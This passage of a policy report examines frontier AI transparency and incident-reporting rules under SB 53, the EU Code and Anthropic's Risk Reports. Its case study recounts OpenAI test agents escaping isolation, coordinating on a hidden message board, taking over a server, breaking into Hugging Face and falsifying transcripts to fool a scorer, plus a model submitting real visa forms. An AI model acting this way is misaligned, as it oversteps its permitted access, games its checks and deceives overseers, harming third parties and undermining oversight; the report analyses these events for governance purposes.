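8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure that the company carries all this out;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that gets around oversight.

A framework can cover all ten without including any test results. Summaries of results belong in the transparency report, which a developer publishes by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts in this report, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the involvement of third-party evaluators. They can put all of this in a system card, where developers usually describe a new model's tests.

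The statute defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only the developer's staff use needs no transparency report. Large developers do send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They send these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they tell the office in writing. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal for submitting them confidentially.

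A reader may need several documents to understand one company's rules. OpenAI (2026), for example, has both a Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and a Frontier Governance Framework. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits to reassess at least every six months whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models. That sounds weaker than the Code's duty to send an update, though the Code's exceptions narrow the difference. Anthropic also addresses SB 53's thresholds in separate compliance documents, because its own policy uses "catastrophic risk" in a plainer and more extreme sense.

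### Anthropic's Risk Reports and Roadmap

Anthropic piloted the Risk Report in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and published the report with an internal review and a review by METR. Anthropic made regular Risk Reports part of its policy in February 2026.

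The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July requires a report every three to six months. The report must cover all publicly deployed models, as well as internal ones whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Anthropic must set out its evidence and safeguards, assess the remaining risk, explain why the benefits justify it, and disclose where its practices departed from the previous report. In August, for example, it disclosed that its contractors' exchanges had gone without biological-weapons filters for eleven months, as The Next Web reported.

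The Frontier Safety Roadmap contains goals for improving safeguards, which Anthropic describes as public goals it will grade itself on, not hard commitments. One is to keep central logs of all critical AI-development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. Such logs would be valuable in an investigation, but the policy doesn't specify how many years Anthropic will keep them.

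Anthropic introduced these documents in the same rewrite that weakened its promise to pause. The employee who led the rewrite says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but says its verdict depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react. thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on for important decisions. Both sides have a point, because the reports can help the public understand why Anthropic went ahead with a model, but promising to explain a decision constrains the company much less than promising to stop.

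### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries used such arguments before AI developers did. The justification in an EU Model Report is similar, especially when the signatory states what would make it fail. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases at an earlier stage, before frontier training continues.

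Suppose a developer wants to train a model for another three months. The model's time horizon for cyberattacks is 11 hours, and the developer doesn't yet have the safeguards for a tier that starts at 40 hours. In its safety case, the developer assumes that the test brought out the model's full ability and that the horizon doubles every four months. By the end of the three months, the horizon would reach about 18.5 hours, well short of the tier.

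If the test brought out only half of the model's ability, the true horizon is already 22 hours and will reach 37. If the test was accurate but the horizon doubles every three months, it will rise from 11 hours to 22. The model stays below the tier in both cases. But if both assumptions are wrong, the horizon will reach 44 hours and the model will cross the tier. A reviewer can work this out because the developer stated the two assumptions separately, rather than writing only that the risk was low.

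Anthropic's policy now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each capability threshold, instead of following a fixed list of controls. The company admits that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately judge whether the arguments are adequate.

### Following one alert through the documents

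Suppose the developer's staff already use this unreleased model to write code. The developer has set an alert threshold of 10 hours, and the result of 11 hours crosses it. The developer has signed the EU Code, is a large developer under SB 53 and publishes Risk Reports under the same rules as Anthropic.

| Document | When the finding should appear | How it could drop out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Test log | The same day | Staff repeat the test with a smaller budget, get 9 hours and keep only that result |
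| Record of the decision | Within days | Managers agree in a call to carry on, and nobody writes down why |
| EU Framework | When the developer revises its forecast | The developer decides that the forecast doesn't need revising yet |
| EU Model Report | When it releases the model; before that, perhaps in general terms in a report on another model | A successor replaces the model before release |
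| SB 53 framework | Only if the developer changes its methods | The framework describes methods and needn't contain results |
| SB 53 transparency report or system card | When it releases the model | The model stays internal |
| SB 53 internal-use summary | Within three months, or later on another schedule | The developer doesn't treat the alert as an assessment, or summarises it as "risk remains low" |
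| Risk Report | In the next report, if the model is in scope | Cyberattacks aren't among the threats the report must cover |
| Roadmap | If the developer changes a goal because of it | The public sees the new goal but not the result behind it |

The biggest gap is that some documents are due only on release. The developer could use the model for a year and then replace it without releasing it, and the result would never appear in a Model Report, transparency report or system card for that model. The ten-year retention period also starts at release, so it would never begin for this model.

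An outsider could learn of the alert soonest through the EU Framework. If the horizon doubles every four months, the model will reach 40 hours in about seven and a half months. A forecast of twelve months would then be out of date, and the developer should correct it. The developer must send the new version within five business days of confirming it, but the Code sets no fixed deadline for making this kind of correction.

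In California, the wait could be longer. If the developer sent its last summary the day before the test, the next is due three months later, when the horizon could be 18.5 hours. On a six-month schedule, it could be 31 hours. Under SB 53, only officials with a specific need to know can then see the summary. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports of critical safety incidents, and expressly lets officials pass those reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government. It has neither provision for internal-use summaries.

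The Risk Report has a different gap. Anthropic's policy requires it to cover known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. A finding about cyberattacks might be included only as evidence about one of these, such as a misaligned model's ability to escape. If the alert had concerned automated research, the developer might have had to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the risk significantly exceeded those it had already analysed. If staff debated that question for six weeks after the test, the analysis could appear 72 days after the test.

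The developer could close most of these gaps with little effort by keeping a register of alerts. Each entry would give the date, model version, score, threshold, decision and who made it. The developer would list every open entry in its summaries to regulators, whether or not it planned to release the model. The EU duty to keep track of key decisions nearly requires such a register, but each signatory can decide what form its records take.

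### What a reader can reconstruct from a real Risk Report

Anthropic published its second regular Risk Report on 14 August 2026, with a coverage date of 15 July. It is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Even close readers can misread a document that long. SiliconANGLE described two categories of risk, whereas *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts three: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

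The report revealed Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 and had no plans to release. Anthropic would not have had to publish a Model Report or transparency report for it. Reporting on a schedule as well as on release has the advantage of covering such models.

A reader can reconstruct much of the reasoning about automated research. One measure is how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. thezvi reports scores of 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview, 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5 and 62.8 per cent for Model 2. The policy sets the threshold at models that could fully replace the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, but it doesn't define that threshold as a score, so a reader can't tell whether 62.8 per cent is close.

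The size of the jump is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the scores are based on. If each score were the percentage of 100 independent tasks that a model completed, chance could easily explain an eight-point difference, but with 1,000 tasks that would be very unlikely. The newer Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview, which is another reason not to read much into a single comparison.

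The policy's threshold can also be reached through a doubling in the pace of progress. The public could see this threshold and the result but not the uncertainty, because Anthropic gave its estimate of just below two only in the private version. The uncertainty matters most when a result is this close to the threshold.

The reasons for the decision are less visible than the decision itself. thezvi suggests that Model 2 might be too specialised for release, too dangerous, or too useful to competitors. These explanations have very different implications for safety.

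For misalignment, the public learned that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" in February to "low", but not how large the increase was. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5 between the report's coverage date and its publication, so the report was not guaranteed to cover that model. If the next report comes six months later, the information in this one will be seven months old by then, and a capability that doubles every four months would have grown by a factor of about 3.4.

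The February report shows how much readers can work out from a clear description of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic had based its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Any reader who knew the sample size could calculate that, even if the 16 had been a random sample and had all given the same answer, up to 17 per cent of the staff could have disagreed.

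### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Some secrecy is justified. A developer shouldn't publish the exact questions on which its model gave useful help with a nerve agent, or a map of the gaps in its monitoring. SB 53 allows redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the removed text for five years, so an investigator can ask for it.

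Redactions to protect trade secrets are harder to judge, because the company weighs the public interest against its own. Anthropic removed text from its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 that would increase the risk of misuse, and commercially sensitive text where it thought the public benefit was too small to justify disclosure. An outsider can't check that judgement without seeing the text. The contents page of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* lists one section only as "Appendix redacted", without giving its topic.

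Protecting a model from copying can also affect customers' records. According to rud.is, Anthropic has a smaller model paraphrase much of the visible text that Claude Fable 5 writes between tool calls, so that the text is less useful to competitors for training their own models. When Anthropic tested this defence by training other models on the transcripts, it clearly reduced their gains on coding and cyber tests, but the biology results were mixed. Anthropic calls the defence "not yet highly robust". A customer's log may therefore contain a paraphrase instead of the model's original text, and an investigator might need to get the original from Anthropic after an incident.

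Developers can withhold text from the public and still show it to regulators, employees and outside reviewers. The AI Office receives Model Reports without redactions, except where national security law requires redactions, and must keep the reports confidential. Anthropic shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, any of whom could object if the public version were misleading. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) drew on a version of the report that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public one.

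But Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and redactions keep the public from meaningfully assessing the report's conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Outside judgement would be most useful for a model just below it, but a heavily redacted report on such a model doesn't need a review unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, asks for one. METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research anyway, but readers shouldn't have to depend on voluntary reviews.

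A better rule would make review compulsory whenever a redaction hides evidence that the conclusion depends on, whichever side of the threshold the model is on. The company could still keep its training methods and attack details out of the public version. It has a much weaker case for withholding the measure, the threshold, the range of plausible results and the decision. Publishing the private estimate of the speed-up would have revealed very little to competitors about how to train a model, but it would have shown the public how close Anthropic thought it was to its limit.

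## Incidents and near misses: what must be reported

Incident rules determine which events a developer must report to a government, how soon and in how much detail. Researchers had no agreed definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). That paper counts both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Reporting laws are narrower and leave out most near misses.

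### What counts, and how soon a report is due

California's SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to bring it out doesn't count.

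SB 53's whistleblower protections also depend on this definition. Luskin (2025) argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that employees shouldn't need events this dramatic before they can safely raise a concern.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting these incidents and adds one for serious cybersecurity breaches.

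New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, built on California's SB 53, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Later amendments brought the act closer to SB 53, but its deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter.

| Rules | Event | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Any of the four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days |
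| | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
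| RAISE Act, as amended | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours |

The EU's deadlines, like California's, start when the developer discovers the incident or its model's involvement in it. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. Even if the tip had been a reportable incident, the two months before Anthropic discovered it would not have counted towards either deadline.

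The required contents differ even more than the deadlines. The copy of SB 53's reporting section at Counsel Stack, a legal database, lists four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it was associated with internal use. The developer may amend its report later but doesn't have to. The EU Code asks for nine:

1. the start and end dates;
2. the harm and who suffered it;
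3. the chain of events;
4. the model involved;
5. the material that shows the model's involvement;
6. what the signatory has done or plans to do about it;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis, including the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed;
9. related patterns from post-market monitoring, such as data on near misses.

The initial report covers the first seven. The signatory then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must keep the records for at least five years. A Californian report could be complete without explaining what caused the incident, which is what other developers would most want to know.

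### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale, also took part. OpenAI ran both models without the safeguards it uses for customers, to measure their full ability, and relied instead on isolating them from the internet.

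The alerts OpenAI describes came from monitoring computers and networks for signs such as scans, outages and unusual account activity. OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored the agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Exchanged messages through a shared server during training, and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of both |
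| 26–27 June | Took control of the server during a test | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff found the message board but advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | A second alert; staff found the takeover, shut the server down and revoked the agents' access |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Resumed the tests on 7 July after making fixes |
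| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
| 16–17 July | – | Learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's public statement, and contacted the company as a customer |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | A third alert; staff began the investigation that led to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | – | Found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and made the connection |

OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own agents until nine days after the break-in began and 23 days after the first security alert. The alert on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's systems that played no part in the break-in. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have learned of its agents' role from the victim, Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of OpenAI's server in their own records.

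The alert on 27 June came within a day or so of the takeover, so detection worked reasonably well, but escalation failed. Responders knew about the message board in June, yet the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of it when they dealt with the second alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

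OpenAI later ran records of the attack through its "auto-review" tool, which uses a second model to check risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments, the tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. Blocking those actions automatically would have helped more than sending another alert to staff, who had let the June test continue.

### What the logs could establish

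OpenAI invited two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at the company, working from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), established that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators could also follow how agents divided the work and why some joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their task.

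Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were trying more to learn how the automatic scorer worked than to steal answers. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were after test materials and solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The investigators had recovered about 17,600 actions from their side. The METR account of the agents' motive probably deserves more weight, because only OpenAI's logs included the agents' written reasoning.

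Those logs had flaws too. A small fraction of the activity was missing, and agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. If that share held for all 1,300, about 90 would be affected, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements may concern different records, but an investigator would clearly be safer with a log that agents can't alter. There was so much material that Wijk and colleagues also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

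Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the formal start, but almost all of their transcripts date from 7 July or later. OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were out of scope. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They could therefore explain a good deal about the agents, but the public has only OpenAI's account of why staff let the June test continue.

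### Why California got no report and the EU did

| Provision | How it applies to the break-in | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: compromised weights | Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI reports no theft of weights | No |
| SB 53: catastrophic risk | An unsupervised cyberattack, but with no known harm near 50 deaths or one billion dollars | No |
| SB 53: loss of control | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt | No |
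| SB 53: deception | Agents falsified records to fool the scorer | Arguable |
| EU: critical infrastructure | No serious and irreversible disruption | No |
| EU: cybersecurity breach | Agents broke into another company's live systems | Yes |
| EU: death | None | No |
| EU: other serious harm | Agents took private code and data, with no lasting damage reported | Doubtful |

California's deception provision is the hardest to apply. Agents tried to falsify, edit and delete their transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. ExploitGym tests hacking, so the exception for tests designed to bring out deception probably doesn't apply. But it is debatable whether a scorer, which grades answers, is part of a developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. The agents defeated its network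 controls, but mostly by exploiting flaws. Even if this behavior amounts to deception, it is reportable under the provision only if it also demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

State officials concluded that the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's wording supports that conclusion for three of the four kinds of incident, which all require harm that didn't occur. On the fourth, deception, officials could reasonably have decided either way.

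OpenAI notified the EU, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (Kara, September 2026) points out. The Code's entry for cybersecurity breaches requires no injury or minimum loss. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, the initial report was due by 25 July. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could have argued that a breach counts only if it causes one of the harms listed in the AI Act's definition, because that definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches.

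California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November without relying on the reporting rules. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit is based on public nuisance and unfair competition. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control but admitted to more than 80 when questioned. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the attorney general also accuses OpenAI of not providing detailed information on dozens of incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

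The state is seeking a court order and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which would probably matter far less to OpenAI than the court order.

### A Medicare portal and 20 visa forms

The complaint also lists alleged incidents involving Australian government websites. If an agent under test uses a stolen login to enter a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the duty to report depends on what the agent does inside.

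If the agent reads a help page and leaves, SB 53 requires no report, and a signatory of the EU Code could argue that the breach wasn't serious. If it copies 10,000 patients' claims, that argument fails and the EU's five-day deadline applies. SB 53 would still require no report, because a loss of privacy is neither a bodily injury nor, at this scale, a billion-dollar loss. If the agent blocks the portal for a week and a patient falls seriously ill for lack of treatment, the loss of control has caused bodily injury and SB 53 applies. The EU's two-day deadline might still not apply, because an outage that ends after a week may not be "irreversible".

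In the visa case, according to Hoefer, Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there, which involved no break-in. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

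On those facts, neither California nor the EU would require a report, because nobody was hurt, the model did not deceive Anthropic, and submitting a form that is open to anyone is not a serious cybersecurity breach.

Whether the visa forms count as a near miss depends on how much the circumstances are allowed to differ from what happened. The twenty incomplete applications were unlikely to hurt anyone, but the model had failed to stay inside a practice environment, and the same failure could do serious harm with a form that orders medicine or cancels someone's benefits. A reporting rule would exclude this case if it were based only on the type of form and not on the failure to stay inside the practice environment.

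### Harm caused by several agents together

Reporting rules work best when one model does something identifiable. Hundreds of agents contributed to the attack at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 30 agents' runs and found that 9 had received tasks that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Someone who read any one transcript could easily have missed the scale of the attack. But all the agents belonged to OpenAI, so at least one company could connect their activity.

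When AI agents from several companies cause an incident together, perhaps nobody could report it. Suppose agents from three developers each send 4,000 requests a minute to a hospital's booking server, which fails at 10,000. Together they bring it down, and a patient who can't reach the hospital suffers a serious injury. Each developer's log contains only routine requests, so none of them discovers an incident and California's 15-day reporting deadline never starts. The EU Code also covers indirect involvement and reasonable suspicion, but none of the three has reason to suspect its agents were involved. The hospital can see the combined traffic, though it may not know whose agents sent it.

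Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, found the same weakness in draft EU guidelines on incidents involving high-risk AI systems, which are separate from the Code. The draft assumed that each incident is a single event caused by a single system. They cite pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which reacted to each other until prices rose without explicit coordination. They want the guidelines to cover cumulative harm and to let outsiders report confidentially. The EU has since postponed its main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so there is time to make these changes.

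### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a research group, argues that current rules don't reliably ensure that anyone reports, independently investigates or learns from such events. Its seven recommendations would have affected the Hugging Face case in different ways:

| GovAI's recommendation | What it could have changed |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI might have had to report the June and early July takeovers |
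| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | OpenAI could not have treated the events as internal research matters |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI would not have set the investigators' scope |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Hugging Face might have identified the intruder sooner |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Investigators might have had fewer gaps to work around |
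| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | OpenAI would have had less to fear from reporting the first alert |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Someone outside might have checked the fixes before testing resumed on 7 July |

Reporting near misses would probably make the most difference, partly because they far outnumber harmful incidents. Suppose one escape in 50 causes serious harm. Out of 80 escapes, a law that covers only harmful ones would produce one or two reports, while a near-miss rule would produce 80. If a particular fault causes 5 per cent of escapes, two reports have about a 10 per cent chance of including an example of it, and 80 reports have a 98 per cent chance. This assumes that harmless and harmful escapes have similar causes, which is plausible when the cause is a badly isolated server but less certain when it is a model's motives.

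Near-miss reports can also arrive in time to prevent something worse. If the alert on 27 June had been reportable, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, the EU's five-day deadline on 2 July, and California's 15-day deadline on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. For the takeover that OpenAI found on 5 July, the five-day deadline would have fallen on 10 July, the day before the break-in. OpenAI arguably owed the EU a report on that takeover anyway, since the Code's wording on cybersecurity breaches isn't limited to attacks on other companies. But a report could have stopped the agents only if an official had read it at once and questioned the decision to resume testing.

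### Volume, liability and secrecy

Setting a threshold would answer the first practical objection, that regulators would receive too many reports. OpenAI reviewed millions of runs after the break-in. If only one run in 1,000 broke some minor rule, a million runs would produce 1,000 reports, most of them trivial. A developer could instead report each case in which an agent gets past a network boundary or reaches an outside system, and send monthly totals for the rest. For companies' own investigations, METR similarly wants developers to log incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, discusses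 combining compulsory thresholds with voluntary channels.

Liability is a harder problem. Hoefer notes that a prosecutor or plaintiff can learn from a candid report what failed and what engineers knew at the time. OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control is now part of the case against it, and other companies' lawyers will have noticed. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests safe harbours that protect companies from liability arising from their reports. It also suggests a kind of bond that developers would pay upfront and get back gradually if they took part in good faith.

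It would be better for a safe harbour to protect only the report, because a broader one could easily become a way to escape responsibility. A court could not use a prompt and honest report as evidence against the developer, but it could still use the logs, and the developer would remain liable for any harm. The developer would lose this protection if it concealed something. This wouldn't remove the fear of lawsuits, because investigators could still learn from the report where to look.

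Outside investigators face a milder form of the problem. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigations, and that this worry influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

Keeping incident reports confidential protects trade secrets and helps stop attack methods from spreading, but it also prevents other developers from learning from the incidents. California keeps the reports confidential, but from 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may struggle to describe an incident usefully without revealing which developer was involved. It could share technical lessons with other developers in confidence and publish the number and type of incidents.

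Too little public information also leads to mistakes. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI's technical report, however, describes the main model as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release.

### The federal process begun in October 2026

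Federal officials were already working on how to respond to AI incidents before the break-in. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May, describes the government's plan to build up its capacity to respond to AI failures. Slides from the same workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish incident reporting from the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. Developers need that exchange as well, since other companies learn nothing from a notice sent to one authority.

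The process sped up in October. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later, it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a way for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents.

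The practices define a "super intelligence control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the measures its operator uses to limit the task or preserve human oversight. Such actions count even if they affect no one outside the developer. A control near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

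The June takeover of OpenAI's server fits the definition of a control incident well, and so does the break-in. The visa forms probably fit too, as Hoefer suggests, if 20 incomplete applications count as "significant". The federal definition is much broader than California's because it depends on whether a control failed, not on how many people were hurt.

It excludes cases in which an adversary directs the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page. That is reasonable for ordinary attacks, but less clearly so when agents influence one another. Many agents joined the Hugging Face attack after reading other agents' messages. A developer shouldn't be able to treat those messages as outside direction when its own agents wrote them.

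The practices also call for tamper-resistant logs, root cause analysis, after-action reports and stronger controls before a system resumes work. These measures cover most of what went wrong at OpenAI between May and July. But the practices are voluntary, and a demand from a White House task force carries no statutory penalties.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California for a stronger law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but no amendment to SB 53's incident definitions seems to have become law by early December. Without new legislation, the Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard, and if it does, failing to meet that standard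 breaks California law.

Because guidance documents are eligible, even voluntary federal practices could become enforceable against developers that opt in. The October practices would first need reporting standards about as strict as California's, but they currently let developers decide whether to report.

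## Checks on the documents: ratings, outside evaluators and audits

Companies write nearly all the documents in which they explain how they manage catastrophic risk. Someone who wants to check those documents can ask:

- Does the framework say enough?
- Does the company follow it?
- If the company follows it, does the risk stay acceptable?

A developer can have a clear framework and follow it honestly, yet still leave the public at risk. For example, it might promise to run a certain hacking test every three months and to act at a score of 60 per cent, and do exactly that, even though the model is already dangerous at 40 per cent.

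Anyone can judge whether a published framework covers enough. Checking whether the company follows it requires records and access to staff. Judging whether the rules are good enough usually also requires testing the models and safeguards.

### Scoring the text

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the research group SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which it adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, and a framework that didn't mention the matter got 0. Commitments worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will".

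Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 per cent, and the lowest score was Cohere's 8. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, 20 points more than Anthropic. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

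The frameworks scored poorly on monitoring. Ten of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less on tracking outside conditions, such as what attackers can do or how cheaply they can bring out a model's abilities. The companies behind those ten tracked only their models' capabilities. Seven frameworks scored 10 per cent or less on test frequency. Only Anthropic scheduled its tests by both time and computing power.

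Companies promised even less about checking their safeguards. None set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as blocking more than 99 per cent of attempts to get around them. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

SaferAI's criteria describe an ideal, and the organisation accepts that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Each total averages very different things, so a framework that scores 34 per cent isn't twice as good as one that scores 17.

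*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies' frameworks with international standards, mainly ISO 31000 on risk management and its counterpart for AI, without scoring them. It found that the frameworks often leave out two explanations the standards call for: why a threshold is set where it is, and how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm.

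The frameworks do better than risk management standards in other respects. They often provide for outside testing, which the standards rarely mention. Companies can also update them quickly, whereas ISO reviews its standards only every five years.

Both studies found that the frameworks don't explain how a test score relates to an amount of risk. The studies share an author, Siméon Campos, and SaferAI staff worked on both, so their findings are not fully independent. But anyone can check this finding by reading the frameworks.

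### Changes that companies don't announce

A rating describes one version of a framework, and companies revise their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and checked whether readers would have learned of each material change from the company's own account of the revision.

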